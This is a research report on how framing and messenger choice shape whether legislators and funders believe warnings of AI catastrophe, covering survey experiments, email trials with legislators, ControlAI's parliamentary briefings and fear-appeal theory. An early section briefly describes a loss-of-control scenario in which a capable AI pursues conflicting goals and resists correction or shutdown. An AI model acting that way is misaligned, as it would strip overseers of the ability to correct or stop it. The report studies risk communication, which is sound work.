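# How framing and choice of messenger affect whether policymakers and funders believe warnings of AI catastrophe

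## What does it mean for a warning of AI catastrophe to be credible?

Catastrophic AI risk is the possibility that AI causes mass deaths, a large-scale loss of human control, or even human extinction. Some researchers and AI company employees warn that this could happen within years. They want legislators to regulate the technology and funders to pay for safety work, but neither group is likely to do much about a warning they don't believe.

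An extreme prediction can make policymakers doubt the person who makes it. In September 2026, the news site Axios asked a member of the US Congress about Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had just quit the AI company Anthropic and said that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade (Solender, 2026, *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings*). "I think he's wrong," said the lawmaker, a committee's senior Democrat who spoke anonymously, adding that anyone who comes with "extreme predictions like that usually undermines their credibility." Dozens of other members called for urgent action after the same warnings. But if this lawmaker's reaction is common, people who believe in the danger must either state it in full and lose some listeners or say less than they think.

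### The claim and how it reached politics

Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) describe two routes to extinction in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*. The first is accidents and misuse, for example when AI gives a small group the expertise to make a biological weapon. The second is loss of control, in which a very capable system pursues goals that conflict with human interests and resists attempts to correct it or switch it off. Swoboda and colleagues also complain that both advocates and critics use "catastrophic", "extreme" and "existential" interchangeably. This makes persuasion harder to study, because two people who answer a question about "catastrophic risk" may have quite different events in mind.

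The claim gained much of its political standing from a single sentence that the Center for AI Safety, a US non-profit, published on May 30, 2023: "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside ..." According to the center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), the signatories included the prominent AI scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Nobody from Meta's leadership signed. The center confirmed each signature by email or personal contact. In a preamble quoted in DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023), the center explained that people found it hard to voice concern about the most severe risks and that a short statement might open up discussion.

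The sentence contains no probability, date, mechanism or policy, which presumably made it easier for people who disagreed about all four to sign. The warnings of September 2026 were more specific. Coxon wrote that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone "by the end of the decade", and Samuel Marks, who still worked at Anthropic, wrote that extinction could come in the next few years. A date makes a warning more urgent but also gives sceptics a specific claim to reject.

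### Frames, messengers and two kinds of credibility

A frame is the aspect of an issue that a message emphasizes, such as extinction, jobs, children or national security. In *Framing*, Entman (1993) added that a frame usually promotes a view of what the problem is, what causes it, how to judge it morally and what to do about it. For example, a national-security frame for AI presents hostile states as the problem and export controls as a natural remedy.

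Entman's best-known example comes from the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who asked people to choose between two responses to a disease expected to kill 600. When told that one programme would save 200 people for certain, 72 percent preferred it to a gamble, but 22 percent did when told that 400 people would die under the same programme. The article *Framing Theory* distinguishes such equivalency frames, which put identical facts in different words, from emphasis frames, which bring different considerations forward. People warning about AI are nearly always choosing between emphasis frames. Extinction and job loss, for example, are different events, so a legislator who responds to only one of them may simply think it is likelier, or easier for a legislature to prevent.

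The messenger is the person or organisation that the audience takes to be making the claim. If a lobbyist sends a committee a memo that quotes a scientist and carries a charity's letterhead, the reader decides which of the three is the messenger. Source credibility is how expert and trustworthy the audience judges the messenger to be. An audience may think a messenger has one of these qualities but not the other. The head of an AI company, for example, knows the technology well but has a commercial interest in how people see it. Timnit Gebru, an AI researcher and critic of extinction warnings, has questioned the credibility of people who switch from praising AI's potential to warning of its dangers. Swoboda and colleagues reply that many signatories of the 2023 statement, including academics, did not share company executives' potential self-interest.

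Message credibility is how believable the audience finds the message itself. Appelman and Sundar, in *Measuring message credibility*, proposed measuring it for news by asking readers how accurate, authentic and believable the content is. The anonymous lawmaker was judging the message when he or she said "I think he's wrong", but the remark about undermined credibility was a judgment of the people who bring such messages. That second remark suggests that making a claim the audience doubts can damage the messenger's own credibility. Someone who knew and respected the messenger might instead find the claim more believable because of who made it.

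*Believing in Credibility Measures*, by Hanimann, Heimann and colleagues, reviewed 259 quantitative studies published between 1951 and 2018. Most separated the credibility of the source, the medium and the message in theory, but not in their questionnaires. When a researcher reports that a message "lost credibility", it is therefore worth checking what the participants rated.

### Five things a warning can change

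A warning can win attention, change belief about whether its claim is true or likely, cause worry, raise support for a policy, or lead to action such as a vote, a hearing or a grant. Studies often group these effects together as "persuasion", although a warning can have some of them on a person without the others. The anonymous lawmaker had heard the warning and disbelieved it, yet supported a new select committee on AI. This was partly to avoid having staff learn the subject in depth, which the lawmaker called "a waste" when the panel could do that work.

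A warning can make people more worried even as they find it less believable. In *Is fear productive when communicating AI x-risk?*, Johanna Roniger randomly divided 1,200 Americans among three articles and a control group. All three articles said that advanced AI could lead to catastrophe through misuse or loss of control. One covered only the dangers, one stressed promising efforts to reduce them, and one moved from fear to hope. The article that covered only the dangers raised perceived risk the most, with 9 percent of its readers rating the risk of extinction "extremely high", against 2 percent of the control group. It raised perceived risk mainly by making readers afraid, but they also found it less credible, which limited the increase.

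Support for a six-month pause in AI development was highest after the frightening article, while support for a federal AI regulator was highest after the hopeful one. For the regulator, though, the differences among the three articles were small enough to be chance. Roniger did the work for a master's dissertation and cautions that it tested too many things without firm hypotheses. The study also used only one article for each tone, so some other feature of the texts could explain the results.

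A person can think an AI catastrophe unlikely and still want governments to make preventing it a priority. Agreement with the Center for AI Safety's sentence is therefore poor evidence that someone expects a catastrophe. For the same reason, two figures cited in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) are compatible. In a July 2023 poll, 70 percent of US voters agreed with the sentence, and in a 2023 survey, the median AI researcher put the chance of extinction or similarly severe disempowerment at 5 percent.

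These distinctions may matter less when comparing the average effects of messages. In *Message Design Choices Don't Make Much Difference to Persuasiveness*, O'Keefe and Hoeken (2021) treat belief, attitude, intention and behaviour as interchangeable for such comparisons, because earlier work found the same average differences whichever one researchers measured. That finding does not cover attention or credibility ratings, and an average over many topics can hide a reversal like the one in Roniger's data.

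### How to read an experiment

In a survey experiment, researchers show different messages to randomly assigned groups and compare their answers. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average at the start, so a later difference between them is probably due to the messages. Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) ran a typical survey experiment in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* They asked Americans recruited online for their views on AI, gave each person one of five packets of articles, and asked again. After removing people who failed a reading test, they had 815 responses.

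Four of the packets were neutral explainers, two of which used humanlike language about AI ("how they think") and two of which avoided it. The wording made no substantial difference to readers' views. The fifth, the "Doomsday" packet, collected articles on catastrophic risks and major harms from AI, and it shifted opinion substantially. Hou and colleagues included it to check whether a single sitting could change readers' views at all. Because the packet differed from the others in its facts, tone and stance, the result doesn't show which of these caused the shift.

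Results are harder to interpret without random assignment. Kestin and Soares polled people before and after a talk at Harvard University by Soares, who argues that superhuman AI would probably kill everyone. Among the 89 people who answered both times, the average estimate of the risk rose from 50.5 to 56.9 percent. The poll had no comparison group, the audience had chosen to come, and some people may have felt pressure to give the answer Soares wanted.

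A field experiment randomly varies real contact with people and measures what they do. A researcher might send legislators one of two emails and count replies or meetings. *How Responsive are Political Elites?* (Costa, 2017) pooled experiments of this type on how public officials answer messages from constituents. These experiments measure real behaviour but provide little evidence about belief, since an office may reply politely to a letter that no one there believes.

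Researchers usually report the result as an effect size, d, which is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation (a measure of how much individual answers vary). If readers of one briefing rate a risk at 4.3 out of 7 on average, readers of another rate it at 4.0, and the standard deviation is 1.5, then d is 0.3 divided by 1.5, or 0.2.

Coe (2002), in *It's the Effect Size, Stupid*, translates effect sizes (d) into percentages, assuming that scores follow a bell curve. At d = 0.2, the average person in the higher-scoring group scores above 58 percent of the lower-scoring group. A randomly chosen person from the higher group outscores a randomly chosen person from the lower group 56 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent if the groups did not differ. If half the lower group favoured a bill, about 58 percent of the higher group would.

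An effect of 0.2 is ordinary in this research. O'Keefe and Hoeken reviewed 1,149 studies of 30 choices that a persuader faces, such as whether to tell a story or use humour, and the typical gap between the better and the worse option was equivalent to a d of about 0.2. For 28 of the 30 choices, the range in which the next study's result would plausibly fall included zero, so the option that is more persuasive on average could well be less persuasive in the next study. Giving more evidence rather than less was one of the two exceptions. All these figures measure the difference between two messages, which can be very small even when both persuade strongly.

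### One briefing, sixteen versions

Imagine that a legislator's office receives this paragraph:

> From: a professor of computer science. AI companies are building systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision, and engineers cannot reliably predict how these systems will behave in new situations. If people lose control of a far more capable system, it could cause human extinction. Congress should require independent tests of the most capable systems before companies release them.

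An experimenter can change a warning's frame by replacing the sentence about extinction, and its messenger by replacing the "From" line, without changing any other words.

| What changes | Version | Wording |
|---|---|---|
| Frame | Extinction | If people lose control of a far more capable system, it could cause human extinction. |
| Frame | Jobs | If employers adopt such systems faster than workers can retrain, millions could lose their livelihoods. |
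| Frame | Children | If such systems reach children untested, they could encourage some of them to harm themselves. |
| Frame | National security | If a hostile state steals such a system, it could use it to attack the power grid. |
| Messenger | Academic | From: a professor of computer science |
| Messenger | Former insider | From: a researcher who resigned from an AI company and gave up shares in it |
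| Messenger | Executive | From: the chief executive of an AI company |
| Messenger | Military | From: a retired general |

Combining four frames with four messengers gives sixteen versions of the warning. Comparing the professor with the general on the same frame isolates the effect of the messenger, and comparing the extinction and jobs frames with the same messenger isolates the effect of the frame. Testing all sixteen would also show whether some pairings work unusually well, as the general might on national security.

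Even with this design, the results could have more than one explanation. The extinction sentence describes a larger harm than the others and, to most readers, a less familiar one, so a weak result could reflect its size or its unfamiliarity. The former insider differs from the executive both in having left the company and in having given up shares to do so. Only another version, in which a researcher resigned but kept the shares, would show whether the sacrifice itself matters. The request for testing also follows more naturally from some frames than from others, since tests before release would do little for a worker whose employer has bought a system that works perfectly.

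### Why legislators and funders may respond differently

Most experiments on AI warnings use members of the public, who read a text alone and don't have to explain their answers to anyone. A legislator may instead read an aide's two-line summary of the same text, and party leaders, donors and voters will all have views on what the legislator does next. In experiments with local politicians, state legislators and the public, Curtis Bram found all three groups similarly willing to entrench their own party's power, with politicians in highly competitive districts among the most willing. A legislator from such a district could fully believe a warning and still ask first which party would gain from a bill that responds to it.

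How much a messenger's credibility matters may also depend on whether the audience already has an opinion. Most theories of persuasion predict that credibility counts for more when people lack the ability or motivation to think hard about a message, and assume that this holds whether or not they already have a view. *The Effects of Source Credibility* (Kumkale, Albarracín and Seignourel, 2010) tested that assumption by looking separately at people forming an opinion and people changing one. In Congress, a member who has already sponsored an AI bill may weigh a messenger quite differently from one who has never thought about AI.

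Direct evidence on whether politicians respond as citizens do is mixed. Sheffer and colleagues, in *Nonrepresentative Representatives* (2018), gave decision tasks to serving politicians in Belgium, Canada and Israel and found them at least as prone to common decision-making errors as other people. Joshua Kertzer compared 162 experimental effects in samples of political elites and of the public, and only 19 differed reliably between the two. But Guntermann and Lenz (2022), in *Replication of "Re-Assessing Elite-Public Gaps in Political Behavior" by Joshua Kertzer*, pointed out that few of the treatments had moved either group, and two groups that both ignore a message will look alike. Among the 28 effects that were statistically significant among the public, 12 differed between the public and elites. The true share is probably lower, because selecting significant results also selects some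 that chance had inflated. It is still high enough that a result from an online panel is best treated as a guess about how policymakers would react.

Kertzer's elites were mainly politicians, civil servants and military officers, not funders. A foundation officer does not face elections but must divide a budget among causes, and money granted to AI safety is money that malaria or pandemic preparedness does not get. The officer can believe the risk is real, worry about it, and still decline a proposal because they think the project would not reduce the risk by much or that other donors already fund enough of this work.

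## How do legislators respond to evidence and outreach?

Findings about the public may not apply to policymakers, so some researchers study policymakers directly. Some show officials evidence in a survey and ask how they interpret it. Others email legislative offices or send people to brief them, then record what the offices do. Few of these studies concern AI. The fullest public record of warning legislators about extinction from AI comes from ControlAI, a British campaign group that counted its supporters but ran no experiment.

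### How officials update their beliefs

Policymakers can learn from evidence that is inconvenient for their party. In *Do Policy Makers Listen to Experts?*, Nathan Lee (2022) surveyed local and state policymakers across the US and showed them established expert findings on three policy debates. Their beliefs and preferences moved towards the evidence, whether the findings suited Republicans or Democrats.

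In an experiment reported in *The Role of Evidence in Politics*, Baekgaard, Christensen and colleagues (2019) asked 954 Danish politicians to interpret figures on how public and private providers of a service performed. The politicians often misread figures that went against their existing attitudes. The researchers had expected more evidence to help, but it made the politicians rely more on those attitudes.

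Lee's policymakers learned what experts had concluded, whereas the Danish politicians had to draw a conclusion from numbers, on a question that divides left from right. This difference may matter for warnings of AI catastrophe, which fall somewhere in between. Many experts have said that the risk deserves priority, but they disagree widely about how likely it is, so a sceptical official can find an expert to agree with.

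Vivalt and Coville, in *How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?*, ran experiments with policymakers and practitioners in international development. Participants predicted what an aid programme would achieve and then saw new results. They paid too little attention to how uncertain the results were, and they changed their minds more when the results were better than expected than when they were worse. If this stronger response to good news extends from aid programmes to forecasts of harm, it would make any warning less persuasive.

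Officials may also respond weakly to scale. In *Understanding and Increasing Policymakers' Sensitivity to Program Impact*, Toma and Bell asked US government officials how much various programmes were worth. The officials' valuations rose much less than proportionally with impact, although they became more sensitive to impact when they saw two programmes side by side or saw the cost per person. Officials who see little difference between helping thousands of people and helping tens of thousands may also see little difference between a disaster that kills millions and one that kills everyone. However, the officials weren't judging disasters, and people may see extinction as different in kind.

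*Partisan disparities in the use of science in policy* (Furnas, LaPira and Wang, 2025) examined the research cited by US congressional committees and think tanks. Committees under Democratic control and left-leaning think tanks cited science more often than their Republican and right-leaning counterparts, and the two sides cited few of the same papers. Citations are an imperfect sign of persuasion, since a committee may cite a study to defend a decision it has already made.

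*Global policymakers and catastrophic risk* (Nathan and Hyams, 2022) reports interviews with civil servants from the UK government, the US Congress, the United Nations and the European Commission, and with people from companies and civil society. Scepticism was one of the four main themes. Interviews like these can show that an objection exists but not how common it is. The interviewees worked on governing new technologies, so they had probably thought about catastrophic risks more than the average legislator has.

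*Local US Officials' Views on the Impacts and Governance of AI*, by Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, surveyed local officials in 2022 and again in 2023, after the release of ChatGPT. The officials expected AI to bring more surveillance, misinformation and political polarisation. Many felt too poorly informed to make decisions about AI, which gives them a reason to open an email from someone who offers to explain it.

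### The email experiment on AI policy

Schiff and Schiff, political scientists at Purdue University, tested what an email to legislators should contain. In late 2021, working with a non-partisan AI think tank, they emailed the offices of all US state legislators, about 7,300 of them. Every email included an invitation to a webinar on AI for state legislators, which they held that December.

The emails came in six versions, which combined three kinds of content with two frames. A third of the offices received a narrative, a third received expert information with a fact sheet, and the remaining third, the control group, received only background on the think tank and a link to its website. Within each group, some emails framed AI as a matter of economic and technological competition and others as a matter of ethics and social effects. The competition narrative described the growing rivalry between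 the United States and China. The ethics narrative was about Robert Williams, whom police wrongly arrested because of a facial recognition error.

Schiff and Schiff counted an office as engaged if someone there clicked through to the story or fact sheet, clicked to register for the webinar, or attended it. According to the abstract of *Narratives and expert information in agenda‐setting*, expert information raised engagement by 28 percent over the control group and narratives by 34 percent. The two frames did equally well, and Schiff and Schiff say the ethical frame engaged legislators of both parties.

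These are relative gains, and the abstract does not give the control group's rate, which is needed to work out the absolute gain. If 3 percent of control offices engaged, a 34 percent increase would mean one more office in every hundred. If 18 percent did, it would mean six more. Either gain would be far smaller than a third of legislators, which is how an advocate might misread "34 percent." Both rates are realistic for emails to state legislators. In a trial on child maltreatment that same year, about 3 percent of legislators clicked on a link and about 18 percent opened the email.

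The gap between 28 and 34 percent is too small to show that stories work better than facts. Each kind of content went to roughly 2,400 offices. If the control rate were 5 percent, for example, the narrative emails would have engaged about seven more offices than the expert emails, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Schiff and Schiff were surprised that stories did as well as technical information on such a technical subject, given how many government programmes try to supply legislators with expertise.

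Two frames that do equally well on average may still appeal to different legislators. Those who clicked on the story of a wrongful arrest may not be the ones who would have clicked on a story about China. An advocate who knows a legislator's interests might therefore gain more from choosing between the frames than the averages suggest.

Engagement was higher in professional legislatures, which have more staff and longer sessions, and in states with less experience of AI policy. The second finding is consistent with local officials feeling uninformed. It also suggests that the same emails would get less engagement today, because legislators know more about AI and receive far more messages about it than they did a year before ChatGPT. The political setting has also changed. *How New Issues Become Polarized*, by Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff, describes early US policymaking on AI as apparently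 bipartisan and examines what can make such an issue partisan.

None of the six emails warned of catastrophe. Robert Williams is a real person who had already been arrested, and American politicians were already familiar with rivalry with China. A story about human extinction has to be hypothetical, and the experiment did not test whether legislators would engage with one.

### Emails on other subjects

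The child maltreatment trial shows what happens after an office opens an email. Purtle, Nelson and colleagues (2022), in *Partisan differences in the effects of economic evidence and local data*, wrote to state legislators about how abuse, neglect and other harmful childhood experiences affect mental health and substance use. Their first email reached 6,509 legislators. One group received national figures, a second received figures for their own state, and a third received state figures plus the cost to public services in that state. Each group's subject line matched the evidence in its email.

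| First email | National figures | State figures and costs |
|---|---|---|
| Opened the email, all legislators | 18.5% | 22.8% |
| Opened the email, Democrats | 19.3% | 28.4% |
| Opened the email, Republicans | 17.8% | 17.4% |
| Clicked to read the policy brief | 2.9% | 3.3% |
| Asked to consult the researcher | 0.2% | 0.3% |

Mentioning costs raised the open rate by 4.3 percentage points, with all of the increase coming from Democrats. It had no detectable effect on how many people clicked through to the policy brief or asked for a consultation. The words "economic impact" in the subject line probably got some offices to open an email that they then treated like any other.

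State figures without costs did no better than national figures, and they did worse among Republicans, 11.3 percent of whom opened the email. This is odd because state legislators in a 2017 survey, especially Republicans, had rated local data and economic evidence as extremely important. Politicians' statements about what would persuade them may not reliably predict what gets their attention.

Even the increase in email opening is uncertain. Purtle and colleagues assigned whole states to each version so that legislators in the same chamber would not compare different emails. They therefore randomised 50 states rather than 6,509 legislators, and legislators in the same state tended to behave alike. When the analysis accounted for this, the result was no longer statistically significant. The data were consistent with anything from almost halving the odds of opening to more than doubling them.

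Purtle and colleagues report the 4.3-point gap in this trial as a 20.8 percent increase, which they calculated by dividing the gap by the average of the two groups' rates. Dividing by the comparison group's rate, which is more usual, gives 23 percent. For the larger gap between the two groups that received state figures, the usual method gives an increase of more than 50 percent, rather than 43 percent.

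A single email may be too little to affect anything beyond whether legislators click on it. Scott, Collier and colleagues (2023), in *SciComm Optimizer for Policy Engagement*, tried a much longer campaign during the COVID-19 pandemic. They randomly assigned 3,034 state legislators on health committees to receive up to 75 emails over about a year and 1,016 to receive none. Each email went out under a researcher's name, with a link to a short summary of evidence on a current problem and an offer to answer questions. On average, each mailing led to two substantial exchanges with legislators' offices, such as requests for a meeting or for testimony at a hearing.

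Scott and colleagues then searched the legislators' social media posts about COVID-19 for about 200 phrases associated with research, such as "evidence-based". Legislators who had received the emails wrote 24 percent more posts containing such phrases. They averaged 1.59 of these posts over 16 months, compared with 1.36 for the other legislators. About 70 percent of all the legislators wrote none.

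This is one of the few trials to record what legislators said in public, not just what they clicked on. But the researchers didn't check whether the posts used the research accurately, and legislators could have cited studies to support views they already held. Because the control group wasn't contacted, the trial also can't separate the effect of the evidence from the effect of a year's contact with helpful academics. Who sent the research may also have mattered. Scott and colleagues cite earlier work in which lawmakers trusted university research more than research from advocacy groups and think tanks, and most organisations that warn about AI are one or the other.

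Schiff and Schiff also cite an earlier experiment in which emotional and threatening language made legislators more likely to open research sent by email. Similar language might help people warning of an AI catastrophe get legislators' attention, but it may not win their support. Winett, Niederdeppe and colleagues (2021) tested advocates' stories on state legislators and found that the stories could undermine support for early childcare policies. Schiff and Schiff's experiment would have counted a legislator who read a story as a success even if the story made them less sympathetic.

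### Briefings in person

A briefer who meets a legislator can answer objections, and researchers can later observe the legislator's position on a real bill. The political scientist Adam Zelizer worked for a couple of years in a Southern state legislature for a caucus, a group of legislators with a shared interest. The Niskanen Center's *Policymakers follow informed expertise* describes Zelizer's experiment, which involved meetings with about 75 legislators and prepared briefings on 16 bills. Each legislator heard about four of the bills, which Zelizer picked at random.

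This design makes good use of a small legislature, because 75 legislators and 16 bills give 1,200 combinations. Zelizer briefed legislators on a random quarter of these combinations, so each legislator could serve as his or her own comparison on the 12 bills not covered by the briefing. *How Responsive Are Legislators to Policy Information?* (2018) points out that theories of lobbying and of legislative committees assume that information affects which proposals legislators support, although little direct evidence had tested this assumption.

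According to Scott and colleagues' summary of one such experiment, legislators who received a non-partisan technical briefing on a bill were 60 percent more likely to support it. This too is a relative figure, but supporting a bill is much closer to legislation than a click is. Zelizer was also an unusually well-placed messenger, working for the legislators' own colleagues. A stranger from an advocacy group would not start with the same trust. Zelizer's dissertation, *Legislating while Learning* (2018), covers three ways legislators learn about policy: briefings, cues from others and group discussions of bills.

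Outside lobbyists have had mixed results. In *The Limits of Lobbying*, Camp, Schwam-Baird and Zelizer reported no effect in four field experiments in two state legislatures. In *Social Lobbying*, Grose, Lopez and colleagues (2022) randomly varied where a lobbyist approached legislators and found that lobbying worked better in a social setting than in an office. The lobbyist's relationship with a legislator may matter as much as the information.

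All of these briefings were about bills that legislators could vote on within months. Warnings about AI often come without a bill, or with a request for an international treaty that no single legislator can deliver.

### ControlAI's briefings on extinction

ControlAI is a non-profit organisation that wants governments to prohibit superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. In September 2024 it began asking British parliamentarians to put their names to a short public statement. Its chief briefer, García Martínez, describes the work in *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*. By February 2026 the group had given 140 introductory briefings, 126 to parliamentarians and 14 to their staff. About 42 percent were for the House of Commons, 35 percent for the unelected House of Lords, and 22 percent for the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures.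 By then, more than 100 parliamentarians had supported the statement.

ControlAI's statement mentions extinction in its first sentence. When the group showed a draft to several MPs and parliamentary staff, they all predicted that nobody would sign anything containing the word. They were wrong, which is probably the campaign's most useful finding. Politicians and their aides may advise a group to drop a frightening word because they mistakenly expect other politicians to avoid it.

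*How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?*, by lgonza and a co-author, reports later figures of 125 signatories by May 5, 2026, 93 of them at Westminster. Among politicians who had not already supported the campaign, about 48.5 percent signed after a meeting. Both writers disclose a conflict of interest, since they belong to a group that collaborates with ControlAI and that some ControlAI staff helped found. *ControlAI's 2025 Impact Report* (Andrea, 2026) gives the rate as about one in two and adds that many lawmakers had never heard of the risk before their briefing.

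A signature is a public act that carries some political risk, so it is stronger evidence than a click. But as with the Center for AI Safety's sentence, it is weak evidence that the signatory expects a catastrophe, because someone who thought extinction far-fetched could sign the whole statement in good conscience. The statement's first sentence reports that Nobel laureates, AI scientists and company heads have called the risk of extinction a priority, which is true whether or not they are right. The second paragraph says that specialised AI helps growth and public services, and that superintelligent systems "would compromise national and global security". The third asks the government to keep its promise of binding rules for the most powerful systems.

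The text therefore combines extinction and national-security frames with prestigious messengers and a request that the government had already accepted in principle. Since every parliamentarian saw the same wording, nobody can tell which part persuaded them. A version without the word "extinction" might have attracted many more names or far fewer. The press has sometimes put security first. *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?* (Ahmed, July 2026) reported that politicians in London increasingly thought it should, and named Luciana Berger, a member of the House of Lords, as the campaign's leading figure.

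The campaign also has no comparison group. Parliamentarians who agree to meet about superintelligence are probably more open to the subject than those who ignore the invitation, so the rate of one in two wouldn't hold for Parliament as a whole. The signatories make up about 9 percent of all parliamentarians in the legislatures that ControlAI approached.

Many of the legislators who signed may have responded more to their colleagues than to a briefing. García Martínez recalls that the first ten signatures were the hardest to get and that growth was steady up to about 40 or 50. After that, supporters began introducing ControlAI to other members, who found it easier to join once people they trusted had done so. The figures from lgonza fit this account. Even if all of the roughly 160 meetings had been with politicians who had not yet signed, a 48.5 percent success rate would have produced fewer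 than 80 signatures. About 40 or more of the 125 signatures must therefore have come by another route, and lgonza attributes only five to ten to emails from constituents.

García Martínez also credits events outside the campaign. Sexualised deepfakes had become a political issue, which led some parliamentarians to doubt that existing law was adequate, and AI was becoming more visible in daily life. Some politicians might have spoken up about AI without meeting ControlAI. But no comparable group of British legislators was talking about superintelligence before the campaign started, so the briefings very likely contributed something.

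lgonza compares ControlAI's campaign with eight others to judge whether its 125 signatures are a lot. Zero Hour, which promotes a climate and nature bill, gathered 192 MPs and 54 peers in about five and a half years, or 45 a year. ControlAI gathered 93 Westminster signatories in 16 months, or about 70 a year, on a much less familiar subject. But the People's Pledge, which campaigned for a referendum on leaving the European Union, signed up MPs faster. It gathered 87 in about a year, while ControlAI's Westminster signatories were split almost equally between the two houses and so included fewer than 50 MPs. The People's Pledge, however, already had the support of 61 percent of the public before it began.

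Support from legislators has led to some parliamentary action but has not won over the government. The House of Lords has held two debates on superintelligence, and in March 2026 a cross-party group of MPs proposed an amendment that would let ministers order the shutdown of AI systems in an emergency. The Labour MP Alex Sobel also introduced a private member's bill, drafted by ControlAI, to prevent the development of superintelligence. According to Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*, private members' bills very rarely become law because Parliament gives them little time.

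More than 70 MPs and peers asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to back Sobel's bill, as Stan reported in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (2026). The government replied that a ban was not the right approach. This may be partly because ministers hear mostly from AI companies and other supporters of the industry. lgonza found records of 530 ministerial meetings with these groups about AI in the 15 months to the end of 2025, and roughly one with ControlAI.

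### Does public opinion reach policymakers?

Legislators also learn from the public which issues matter, and ControlAI tries to make use of this by helping constituents write to their representatives. If public concern leads Congress to pay attention to an issue, a message that persuades voters could eventually influence politicians who would have ignored it in a briefing.

*Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers* (Schiff, 2024) looked for signs of this in data from 2017 to 2019. The study compared 4.9 million public tweets with the hashtag #AI to 1,477 tweets about AI by members of Congress and 5,773 *New York Times* articles. Schiff used keywords to identify whether each text framed AI in terms of innovation, ethics or international competition.

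Congress tweeted more about AI in weeks when the public did. An increase of one standard deviation in public tweets went with 22.4 percent more tweets from Congress, or about one and a half extra tweets a week from the whole of Congress, on top of an average of 6.7. A similar increase in congressional tweets went with only 2.4 percent more from the public. A second analysis, which related each group's tweets to the others' tweets from the previous two weeks, also suggested that Congress followed the public.

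The pattern held for AI in general and for innovation but not for ethics or competition. For ethics, the estimated increase was 13.1 percent, and the data were too sparse to distinguish it from zero. The study might have missed a real effect, so this result doesn't show that Congress ignores the public's ethical concerns. Members of Congress were talking about ethics more and more, and by the end of 2019 it featured in about half of their tweets on AI, but they didn't appear to be following the public in doing so.

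Schiff warns that the results do not prove causation. A news event could prompt the public to tweet on a Monday and members of Congress to tweet on a Thursday, without either group influencing the other. People who used the hashtag #AI in 2018 were also unrepresentative of the public and probably included many technology enthusiasts, which may be why only about 5 percent of their tweets concerned ethics. The study did not have a separate category for catastrophic risk, and Schiff notes that the "AI safety" frame became popular only later.

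Other research suggests politicians listen to some members of the public more than others. A 2019 study of 100 policy topics, which Schiff cites, found that Congress did not follow the general public's priorities but responded somewhat to more attentive groups, such as party supporters. CSMaP's *How Do State Lawmakers Decide What to Prioritize?* (2025) reports a similar result for state legislators, who respond to both constituents and national politicians, and most strongly to politically engaged partisans in their own states. A message that slightly worries most voters may therefore have less effect on a legislature than one that prompts a committed minority to write letters.

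### What clicks leave unmeasured

Researchers count clicks partly because, as Purtle and colleagues explain, it has become harder to get state legislators to answer surveys, whereas software can record what an office does with an email without taking up anyone's time. But Purtle and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell whether a legislator, an aide or an intern clicked.

The reason for the click is also unknown. Someone might open a warning about extinction because it is alarming, because the sender is famous, or because it sounds absurd enough to show to a colleague. Someone who opened it for its absurdity would raise the engagement rate while thinking less of the sender. This hardly matters for an ordinary email about childcare, but when many people find a claim hard to believe, a high engagement rate could be a sign of disbelief.

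Replies are not a much better measure of belief. In 2020, researchers emailed more than 7,000 state legislators letters about issues such as gun control and education, some written by people and others by GPT-3, an early language model from OpenAI. Brookings' *How generative AI impacts democratic engagement* reports that offices answered the GPT-3 letters almost as often as the human ones, with response rates differing by only 2 percent. A reply therefore doesn't even show that the office had worked out who wrote the letter.

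A better test would be to send legislative offices randomly chosen versions of a warning, then ask the legislators in a separate survey how likely they think a catastrophe is and how much they trust the sender. Low response rates would make this expensive. Where AI bills are pending, researchers could more cheaply use Zelizer's method of briefing each legislator on a random selection of bills. This would show whether a warning wins support for legislation, but not necessarily whether legislators believe it.

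## Do frightening messages persuade or backfire?

A legislator who hears that AI could kill everyone may take the warning seriously because it is frightening, or dismiss it for the same reason. Since the 1950s, psychologists have studied fear appeals, which are messages that try to persuade by describing a threat to the audience. Most of their experiments concern health, and most used students as participants. Researchers usually measured attitudes, intentions or behaviour, and seldom asked whether people believed the message or trusted its source.

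Some research suggests how fear might damage a messenger's credibility. *Appeal to fear in health care* describes work from 1953 in which Janis and Feshbach identified three defensive reactions to alarming messages. Some people stopped paying attention, some became hostile to the communicator and rejected the arguments, and others avoided the subject by forgetting the message or playing down the danger. A legislator who calls a warning exaggerated could therefore be giving a considered judgment or getting rid of an unpleasant feeling, and an advocate can't easily tell which.

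### How Witte's model works

The communication researcher Kim Witte proposed the extended parallel process model in *Putting the fear back into fear appeals* (1992), partly to explain why some fear appeals fail. Witte applied the model to public warnings about health and environmental hazards in *Generating Effective Risk Messages* (1995).

In the model, people first judge the threat by how bad the harm would be (severity) and how likely it is to happen to them (susceptibility). If the threat seems trivial or irrelevant, they stop there and the message has no effect. If it seems serious, they become frightened and go on to judge efficacy, which means whether the recommended response would work and whether they can carry it out. When a message recommends nothing, people still judge efficacy, but they rely on experience and existing beliefs.

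People who think they can deal with the threat try to reduce the danger by changing their attitudes, plans or behaviour, which Witte calls danger control. Those who think they can't try to reduce their fear instead. They may avoid thinking about the subject, deny that it is serious, or feel manipulated and resist (reactance). These defences get in the way of useful action, as when someone who is denying the threat of AIDS doesn't ask a partner to use a condom.

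Perceived threat determines how strongly people react to a warning. Efficacy, their belief that they can do something about the threat, determines whether they try to reduce the danger or only to manage their fear. Suppose a legislator has moderate confidence in a bill that would require safety tests for AI systems. A warning about accidents might make the bill seem worth supporting. A warning about extinction might make the same bill look hopelessly inadequate, and the legislator might lose interest in both the bill and the problem. Witte's "critical point" is where perceived threat begins to outweigh efficacy. People with high efficacy never reach it, while people who believe that nothing can be done reach it as soon as they feel threatened.

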